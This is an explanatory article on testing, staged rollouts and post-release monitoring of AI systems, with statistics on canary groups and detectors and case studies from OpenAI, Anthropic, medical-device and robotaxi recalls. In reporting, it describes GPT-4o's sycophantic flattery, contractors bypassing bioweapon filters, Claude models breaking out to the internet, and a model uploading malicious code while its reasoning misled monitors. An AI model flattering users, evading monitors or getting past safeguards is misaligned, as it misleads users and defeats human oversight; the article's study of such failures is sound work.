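The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started a rollback that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

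A larger A/B test with the same measures would probably have given the same answer more precisely. The test accurately measured what users liked and how often they returned. But a person who is becoming delusional and talks to ChatGPT for hours every day also counts as a returning user, so some of the harm would have improved the score. The public could compare conversations, which people in the A/B test had little opportunity to do. A user may think a compliment is deserved, but the pattern becomes obvious when thousands of people post the same one.

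Another weakness of the comparison was its baseline. OpenAI tested HH against its existing model, a March version called GG, which it restored in the rollback. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. If every version is slightly more flattering than the last and users slightly prefer it, each A/B test will look like a success while the flattery keeps growing. A comparison with a much older version, or with a fixed standard, would show the total change.

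OpenAI decided that bad behaviour could block a launch even when A/B results were good, and it planned an alpha phase for volunteers. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and users' long-term satisfaction, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

The volunteers might well have caught HH, since enthusiastic users recognised its flattery within two days, but they would be less likely to reveal harm to people in crisis. The commercial incentive also remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

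### How a tiny share becomes a large number

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates what percentage of ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental-health crisis or of unusual attachment to the chatbot. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users. The last column shows how many such people a beta with 5,000 participants would include in a week if the participants resembled the public.

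| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Expected among 5,000 beta users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 3.5 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 7.5 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 7.5 |

The rows overlap, because one person can show several of these signs. They also don't measure harm caused by ChatGPT, since any group of 800 million people includes many in crisis, and some of them seek out a chatbot for help. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI turn to it for emotional support or other mental health help. Among users with severe psychological distress, the share is almost half.

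These estimates are uncertain, and OpenAI warns that they may change materially. It compares detecting such cases to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose the true share of users with signs of psychosis or mania were 0.02%. A detector that caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged one in 2,000 other users would produce an estimate of 0.07%, and nearly three-quarters of the people it flagged would be false alarms. A detector that missed most real cases would instead underestimate the share. Mental-health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5–15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

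Three or four people in a beta are too few to show whether a new version makes things worse. Suppose an update increased the number of users with signs of psychosis or mania by a fifth. An A/B test with 100,000 people in each group would find about 70 such users with the old version and 84 with the new one, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, the company would need about 620,000 people in each group and a detector that worked equally well on both versions. Across 800 million users, the same increase would mean another 112,000 people with these signs every week.

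## Widening access in stages and watching for failures

A company can limit the damage from failures that a beta test missed by releasing the product in stages. A staged rollout is also the largest and most realistic test the product gets before everyone has it.

### From canary group to full release

Suppose a company wants to replace an assistant that has 10 million conversations a day. Engineers keep the old version running and move a random 1% of users, the canary group, to the new one. They assign whole users rather than single conversations, so each person stays on one version long enough for slow effects to appear. They compare the canary group with everyone else over the same hours, since a school holiday or a big news story will affect both groups.

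A random 1% of users should include about 1% of the people with old phones and 1% of those who write in Somali. If the company instead starts with a single data centre, it may miss faults that depend on hardware used elsewhere.

As in a beta test, the company sets the length of each stage and the stopping rules beforehand. One confirmed case of the model giving a dangerous drug dose might be enough to pause the rollout. For common failures, engineers compare the old and new versions' failure rates. If the old version invents a citation once in 1,000 conversations, the canary group should produce about 100 cases a day at that rate. A 20% increase would be hard to tell from chance on the first day, but two days of data give about an 80% chance of detecting it.

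The company should also decide in advance how often to check. If engineers test the difference once a day for five days, and stop the update whenever a gap at least that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, they have about a 14% chance of stopping a harmless update.

If the canary stage goes well, the company might move to 10% of users, then 50%, then everyone. If it goes badly, engineers roll back to the old version, which is quickest when that version is still running and they know which change to reverse. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back the flattering GPT-4o update. A rollback can't unsend an email or recover a deleted file, and false information that the new version saved in its memory of a user may still cause errors in the old version's answers.

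### How long to wait at each stage

A 1% stage gives the company 100,000 conversations a day. By the rule of three, it needs 300,000 without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000, which takes three days. Ruling out one in 10 million takes 30 million conversations, or 300 days. The last three columns of the table show how long each stage would have to run without a failure:

| Share of users | Conversations a day | To rule out 1 in 100,000 | To rule out 1 in 1 million | To rule out 1 in 10 million |
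|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 3 days | 30 days | 300 days |
| 10% | 1 million | 7 hours | 3 days | 30 days |
| 50% | 5 million | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 6 days |
| 100% | 10 million | 43 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

A 300-day stage is impractical for most AI products. GPT-4o, for example, had five major updates in a year, or about four every 300 days. A more realistic plan of three days at 1%, three at 10% and two at 50% would cover 13.3 million conversations. If none of them contains a failure, the company can rule out failure rates above about one in 4.4 million. At full release, a failure at that rate would still happen about twice a day.

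Releasing slowly doesn't reduce the number of people who experience a very rare failure before the company can detect it. If the rate is one in 10 million, 30 million conversations will contain three failures on average, whether they take place over 300 days or three. A small stage helps most with faults that are fairly common and take time to notice. Suppose the new version deletes a customer's files once in 10,000 conversations, and engineers take two days to notice. About 20 customers lose files during a 1% stage, compared with 2,000 if the company releases to everyone at once.

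The waiting times in the table also assume that the company learns of each failure immediately. A customer may not discover a wrongly cancelled booking until the day of travel, so three days without a complaint may be only weak evidence that no failure has occurred. A stage should last at least as long as people usually take to notice the failure. It should normally include a weekend, because people use the product differently when they are not at work.

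### Choosing a share of traffic or a type of user

A company can also widen access by type of user, for example starting with its own staff, then admitting selected businesses, paying customers and finally the public. This gives it more control over who might suffer from a fault or misuse the product. But the results are harder to generalise, because software engineers at a bank may never ask the questions that a lonely teenager would.

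Releasing a product to a random share of the public is a poor test of deliberate misuse. Suppose the product has 5 million users and one in a million is a determined criminal. A release to a random 1% of users has about a 5% chance of including any of these criminals, but the full release will include about five. For this kind of risk, restricting access to organisations the company has checked offers more protection than starting with a random 1%.

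GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019, is an early example of a staged release. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Anyone could download each version, so the stages limited the capability of the public model rather than the number of people who could use it. If a problem had appeared, OpenAI could have withheld the larger versions, but it could not have recalled those it had already published.

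OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. By then, withholding the full model offered less protection than it had in February, because two graduate students at Brown University had published their own replica in August.

Companies now usually run their most capable models on their own servers, where they can withdraw access. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The model is unusually good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic wanted these organisations to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. The programme, Project Glasswing, found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

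The same article reports that a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic got around the restrictions by exploiting a flaw to obtain a key to its models. They used the models for work outside their assignments. For about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons, though nobody took the model itself. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and cut it off within 90 minutes.

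GPT-6 Astra's limited release lasted only days, which is long enough to find a broken feature but too short to reveal harm that builds slowly.

### Watching the live product

After release, companies learn about failures from several sources, including automatic graders that can check every conversation and flag suspicious ones. Some graders work live and can block an action. Others check the records later, when it may be too late to prevent harm but the company can still stop it from happening again. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats the two kinds separately, as blocking interventions and asynchronous monitoring.

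In a sampled audit, people read randomly chosen conversations, including ones that the graders passed. This can reveal common failures that nobody told the graders to look for, but it is a weak check for rare ones. If staff read 3,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing wrong, they can rule out only missed failures that occur in more than one in 1,000 conversations. At 10 million conversations a day, the graders could still be missing up to 10,000 failures daily.

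User reports cover what people notice and take the trouble to describe. Incident reports are more formal accounts of harm, and may come from a customer, a hospital or the police. They can reveal harm that never appears in a conversation, such as an injury after someone followed the assistant's advice.

A company can have a record of a failure without knowing about it, as Anthropic did for 72 days with Claude's false police tip. Other failures produce no alert at all. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with chemical and biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious messages.

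Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about the flagged transcripts, but it can't show how many concerning ones Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic concluded that there was an increased likelihood of similar problems it did not know about.

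### Why most alarms are false

The false alarms that complicate OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis are also a problem for live monitoring. Suppose the assistant gives dangerous advice in one of every 100,000 conversations. A grader detects 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. On a day with 10 million conversations, it produces these results:

| | Conversations | Flagged |
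|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice | 100 | 90 |
| No dangerous advice | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |

Only 90 of about 10,090 alerts (0.9%) are real. At two minutes per alert, checking them all would take 42 people working eight hours a day. After a few hours of reading harmless conversations, a reviewer might easily dismiss a real failure. For half the alerts to be real, the grader would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 110,000 harmless conversations.

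The daily number of alerts isn't much help either. If an update doubled the rate of dangerous advice, the grader would produce about 90 more alerts a day, but chance alone typically moves the total by about 100 in either direction.

One solution is to have a second model check the alerts. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would keep 81 of the 90 real cases and only about ten of the false alarms, so 89% of the remaining alerts would be real. But two language models often make the same mistakes. If the second model kept half the false alarms, about 5,000 would remain, and fewer than 2% of the remaining alerts would be real.

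Anthropic's search of 481 million records for break-ins by Claude also had two stages. A first scan picked out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Anthropic then had Claude review those, and it found the four known cases again. The first scan looked for internet access rather than misbehaviour, so most of the 9.2 million records were not strictly false alarms. People could never have read them all, so the result depended on Claude's judgement.

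A model's own reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that read Claude's reasoning afterwards missed the worst one, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software repository. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated that as true. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

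A company can estimate how many failures its graders miss by secretly adding known failures to the conversations they check. If the graders catch 90 of 100 planted failures, their detection rate is roughly 90% for failures like those. The company learns little from this test about kinds of failure that nobody has thought to plant.

### Three faults in Claude's servers, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that users noticed but monitoring and canary groups failed to catch. The faults were in the software and servers that run Claude, not in the models.

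On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's system began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts, where they got worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how requests were spread across servers (load balancing) and unintentionally sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

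Some users were affected much more than these averages suggest, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. But on Google's cloud service, the fault affected fewer than one request in 250,000, so an auditor testing Claude there would almost certainly have missed it.

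A second fault began on 25 August, when an incorrect setting made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code. At about the same time, another update exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, and Claude sometimes excluded the most probable next word from its choices. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, which also hid the compiler fault. They later removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause of the original problem.

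The compiler fault was hard to reproduce. It occurred only in certain configurations, and switching debugging tools on or off could make it appear or disappear. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the model, and releases changes to small canary groups first. It concluded that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. The scores were also too noisy. Suppose normal answers pass a test 90% of the time and answers from the wrong servers pass 70% of the time. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall pass rate falls by only 0.16 percentage points, and engineers would need about 550,000 answers from each version to detect the difference reliably. If 16% of requests go to the wrong servers, the pass rate falls by 3.2 percentage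 points, and about 1,600 answers from each version would be enough.

The increase on 29 August also shows a limit of canary groups. A canary test in early August would have covered only the milder form of the fault. A later change to the load balancing made the fault worse, and engineers did not immediately connect that change to the jump in complaints on 29 August.

User reports eventually exposed the faults. People began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. If people who got bad answers complained five times as often as everyone else, total complaints would rise by only 3% with 0.8% of requests affected, but by 64% with 16% affected. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported. The three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms,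 so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

By late August, the reports were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation. It rolled back the change that inserted stray characters on 2 September and began fixing the routing on 4 September, 30 days after that fault began. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service.

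### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Six months later, users again noticed a decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

One was a deliberate trade-off. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much Claude Code thinks before answering, because long waits made the program seem frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter delays for most tasks, but the company misjudged how much users would mind the drop in quality. It reversed the change on 7 April, after users said they would rather have the better answers.

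Another change, on 26 March, was meant to make Claude Code clear its old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, so that resuming would be cheaper and faster. Because of a programming error, it kept clearing the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude remembered less and less of why it had chosen its approach, so it became forgetful and repetitive.

The error got through several human and automated code reviews, tests of individual parts and of the whole program, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that someone had left idle and then resumed, so testing any number of fresh sessions would not have revealed it. Staff were also less likely to encounter it because many used a different build from the public one. Two unrelated experiments then made the error hard to reproduce. One of them hid it in most sessions, even when engineers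 tested the public build. Finding the cause took more than a week.

The third change, released on 16 April, was an instruction for Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no decline. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

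Because the changes affected different users at different times, their combined effect looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic credits users who sent feedback through the feedback command, or posted examples that others could reproduce, with helping it find the faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an unusually thorough outside analysis by Stella Laurenzo, who examined 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her analysis, but the symptoms fit the causes it found.

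User reports are less likely to reveal failures when nobody is watching the system. One user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that someone working with Claude can see a drop in quality and correct it, but in an automated process the drop may go unnoticed until several tasks later. As companies let agents do more work unattended, fewer people will be able to notice problems and report them.

Anthropic said more of its staff would use the public build and it would test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions more widely. For changes that might make Claude less capable, it promised gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a change runs for a while before reaching more users. A canary group could have caught the memory error, but probably only if engineers had compared resumed sessions separately, because the effect might have been too small to see in an average over all sessions.

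### Gaps in monitoring practice

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected similar problems from across the industry for NIST. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sorted monitoring into six categories: whether a system works as intended, its infrastructure, its effects on users, its security, its compliance with rules, and its impact on society.

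They found no trusted standards for monitoring deployed AI. Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to measure or what to do when a measurement looked wrong. Correct answers to compare with a system's output often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist. Logs are scattered across many servers, which makes it hard to reconstruct what happened. People who check outputs by hand may not keep up as a product gains users.

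One workshop participant warned that users either ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Collecting more detailed feedback also risks invading users' privacy, the same problem that slowed Anthropic's engineers in 2025. Workshop participants spent a larger share of their discussion on the effects on users than the papers did, which Rao and colleagues think may mean that researchers have neglected these effects.

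Companies also have little incentive to share what they find. Competition encourages fast releases, and publishing an incident can bring legal trouble. Public databases of AI incidents use different inclusion criteria, so comparing their totals reveals little. Some harms don't resemble incidents because they are spread so thinly over thousands of people that nobody can see them in any one case.

Rao and colleagues report what practitioners find difficult, but they did not measure how often monitoring fails. *New Report*, NIST's summary of their work, lists some basic questions as still open, including how often to monitor and how to combine automatic and human checks.

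Outsiders have had only limited chances to check a developer's monitoring. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised the rating to reflect uncertainty after the hacking incidents in its tests, though the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

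METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

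Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. If the reviewers are right that safety currently depends on limited capabilities, a good record with today's models is weak evidence that more capable ones will be safe.

### Legal duties to report serious incidents

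The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure such as a power grid. Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights also count.

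The Act requires only that developers report without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies it sets deadlines for a first report: two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The Act includes a similar duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the main rules for these systems until at least December 2027.

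California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law covers a narrower set of events than the EU's. These include death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

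If a chatbot's advice contributed to one person's death, the developer might have to report the death under EU law but not under SB 53. Neither law would normally require a report about the failures ordinary users are most likely to meet, such as Claude Code forgetting its reasoning or ChatGPT flattering its users.

The California deadline starts when the developer discovers a failure, and the deadlines in the EU code start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A company that doesn't notice a failure therefore has nothing to report. Strict reporting rules may discourage companies from looking for failures unless regulators also require adequate monitoring.

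California's rules could still change. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill that would have overridden a substantial amount of state AI law. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing no bill.

### The argument over learning from release

OpenAI calls its policy of gradual public release "iterative deployment". In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman argued that releasing a series of increasingly capable systems gives people, governments and institutions time to adapt. Gradual release also gives developers many chances to correct mistakes, whereas a company that kept its work secret until it had a very powerful system would have to get everything right the first time.

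*How we think about safety and alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) contrasts this with the company's caution over GPT-2, when OpenAI treated the arrival of very powerful AI as a single moment to prepare for. The company now expects steady progress, in which experience with each system helps make the next one safe.

Past incidents give this argument some support. User reports revealed the faults in Claude's servers and the memory error in Claude Code, which no test before release had found. Outside reviewers also rely on experience from public use. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR based some of its confidence that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. Those weeks are good evidence only about failures that are common and easy to notice.

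One objection is that the people who bear the risk have not agreed to it. A volunteer in a drug trial reads about the dangers and signs a consent form, but someone in a canary group usually doesn't know that the product has changed. Some of the people affected never chose to use the product, such as a job applicant whom an employer's new assistant wrongly rejects. A defender of gradual release could answer that releasing to everyone at once would expose more people, also without their consent. This is a good argument for a small first stage, but it doesn't justify releasing a product that needed more testing.

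Commercial pressure makes that judgement harder to trust. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (September 2026), Joe Benton, who left for METR, argues that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety, and that together they are on track to impose an unprecedented level of risk on society. He is writing about AI development in general, not staged rollouts, but if he is right, a company may stop testing too early and say it will learn from the remaining uncertainty after release.

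Learning from release also depends on people being able to recover from the first serious failure. If an update makes a chatbot forgetful, the company can reverse it and apologise. But if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, a small canary group offers little protection, because one user may be enough to cause the harm and a rollback can't undo it. For such dangers, developers have to rely on testing before release and on restricting who gets access.

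A developer also can't roll back copies of a model that people have already downloaded, as with GPT-2. Rao and colleagues list tracking the effects of downloadable models as an unsolved problem. A developer could first offer a model only on its own servers, where it can still change or withdraw it, and release it for download once that trial has gone well. But people who download the model can remove its safeguards, so the trial would not show what they could do with it afterwards.

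## How often serious failures appear only after release

Nobody has yet measured how often AI systems pass their tests and then fail seriously in public use. A proper study would start with a complete list of released systems, including those that never made the news. Researchers would define a serious failure before looking at any results and follow every system for the same length of time, because a model released last month has had little chance to fail. They would also need to know what each developer's tests had found, because a fault the developer knew about before release did not escape testing.

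If 5% of systems fail seriously within a year, measuring that share to within two percentage points would require a list of about 460 systems. There are enough AI medical devices for this, since US regulators have authorised well over 1,000, but only a few companies run driverless taxis or build leading language models.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI medical devices it has authorised, most of which analyse medical images. About 97% of the listed devices reached the market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. This route does not require a trial on patients. The FDA also publishes a database of recalls. A recalled device doesn't always leave the hospital, since the manufacturer may only need to correct its software or instructions.

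*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 devices checked against the recall database in November 2024. The researchers counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event, for a total of 182. Diagnostic or measurement errors were involved in 109 events, and 79 of the 182 (43%) began within a year of clearance.

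The 43% is a share of recall events, not of devices. Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five, adjusting for devices that had not been on sale that long. The risk was therefore highest in the first year, then fell to about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024. The two studies report different results:

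| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices recalled | 60 of 950 (6.3%) | 43 of 903 (4.8%) |
| What the timing figure counts | Each pairing of a device and a recall | Each recalled device |
| Time from authorisation to recall | 43% of events within a year | Median of 458 days |
| Evidence gap examined | No reported clinical validation | No information on whether a clinical study took place |
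| Association with recall | Odds ratio 2.8 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) | Hazard ratio 1.39 (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52) |

The timings are compatible, because if 43% of recall events came within a year, the median event came somewhat later. Lee and colleagues found 17 more recalled devices, which is harder to explain. They searched about three months later and included 47 more devices, but that probably doesn't account for the difference. The teams also identified recalls differently. Ren and colleagues took theirs from a dataset that Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) had compiled for *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*.

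The results on clinical evidence differ mainly because the statistical models differ. An odds ratio of 2.8 means that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. A hazard ratio of 1.39 means that, at any given time, devices with missing information were 39% more likely to be recalled than devices with a clinical study. The interval around the hazard ratio includes 1, which would mean no difference.

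Yet the raw counts in the second study resemble the first study's result. Manufacturers recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those with missing information, so the odds of recall were about three times as high without a reported study. The association shrank when Ren and colleagues included more than 30 characteristics in a model that pulls weak effects towards zero. Some of these were problems that users or manufacturers had reported after release. If poor testing causes problems that lead to recalls, comparing only devices with the same reported problems hides part of the effect of poor testing. With only 43 recalls, the model's estimates were also imprecise.

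Neither study shows that clinical trials prevent recalls. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference, which could explain some of the association they found if hardware makers are less likely to run clinical studies.

Among the 43 recalled devices in the second study, the most frequently reported problems were problems of use, which include staff using a product in ways the manufacturer didn't expect. These affected 12 devices, while faults in running the software affected 11 and unexpected results affected 10. Ren and colleagues took the problems from separate safety reports, which may concern something other than the reason for the recall. Their data therefore don't establish their conclusion that problems of use most often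 triggered recalls.

A patient trial would probably have caught some of the diagnostic errors. A trial with 500 patients is almost certain to include an error that affects 1% of patients, but has only a 5% chance of including one that affects one in 10,000. Neither recall study gives the error rates behind the recalls, so nobody can calculate how many of the errors a trial of that size would have caught.

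Public records rarely show what testing had found. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025 to registered trials. Three of those trials examined outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or serious illness. The researchers found the trials through links on FDA summary pages, so they may have missed others.

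### Cruise and Waymo recalls

US companies must report safety defects in driverless cars as recalls, even if a software update has already fixed them. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes the filings. These describe individual faults in more detail than the medical studies do, but seldom include the results of tests done before release.

In early 2023, a car from Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, ran into the back of a bus at about 10 miles per hour. The bus had two sections joined by a flexible connection. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the car lost sight of the front section and predicted the rear section's movement from where it expected the front to go, so it braked too late. By then, Cruise's fleet had driven over a million miles without a human driver and had no other collision of this kind.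 However, the recall filing, Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) of 3 April, covers only software versions whose numbers apparently indicate January and February 2023, so the faulty versions may have driven far fewer than a million miles.

Cruise's simulations suggested that such a crash was extremely unlikely even in similar conditions, so randomly chosen tests would probably have missed the fault. A simulation that varied the positions of the bus and car to cause a collision might have found it.

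A much more serious failure followed on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit them and stopped. The software misclassified the impact as a side collision and started to pull the car over, dragging the pedestrian forward. Cruise's November filing, *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure that rare would take 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision. The filing doesn't include the fleet's total mileage.

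Test-driving on that scale would have been impractical, but simulating a person lying in front of the car was feasible. After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and simulating similar circumstances. The filing does not state whether anyone had tried such a simulation before the crash.

Some recalls concern faults that a company already knew about. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. Waymo had identified a need to handle these barriers better and was updating its software when NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. A closed gate is easy to set up on a test track, but the filing doesn't record whether Waymo found the problem before the first collision, or how far its cars had driven by then.

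### School buses and a fault that arrived in an update

US drivers must stop when a school bus is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars sometimes stopped for a bus but drove on too soon. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the fleet had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week.

The faulty behaviour did not appear in those 100 million miles because it was new. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), it began with a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. A car waiting for a school bus could misclassify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The first known case occurred on 22 September, after roughly two million miles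 of wide use.

A feasible test could probably have caught this fault. Waymo's chief safety officer said that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week (Education Week, 2026). At 5,000 a week, the fleet would have had about 45,000 encounters in the nine weeks before every car received the fix. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, which would be one for every 3,750 encounters. A test with about 11,000 realistic simulated encounters would have a 95% chance of showing a failure that common. The true rate was probably higher, because not every violation leads to a citation, so a smaller test might have been enough.

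Waymo tested its fix and installed it in every car by 17 November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it was in place. Schools in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing the street.

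The later violations may have different causes. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Testing the driving software alone would not have revealed this failure, but testing the whole service, including the assistants, might have.

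Five human drivers also passed the same bus. Education Week reports a survey-based estimate that drivers in the US break school bus laws 42 million times a year. Waymo says its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses, and no collision occurred in the cases covered by the recall. A fair comparison would need the number of violations and school bus encounters for both groups.

### Floods and closed lanes

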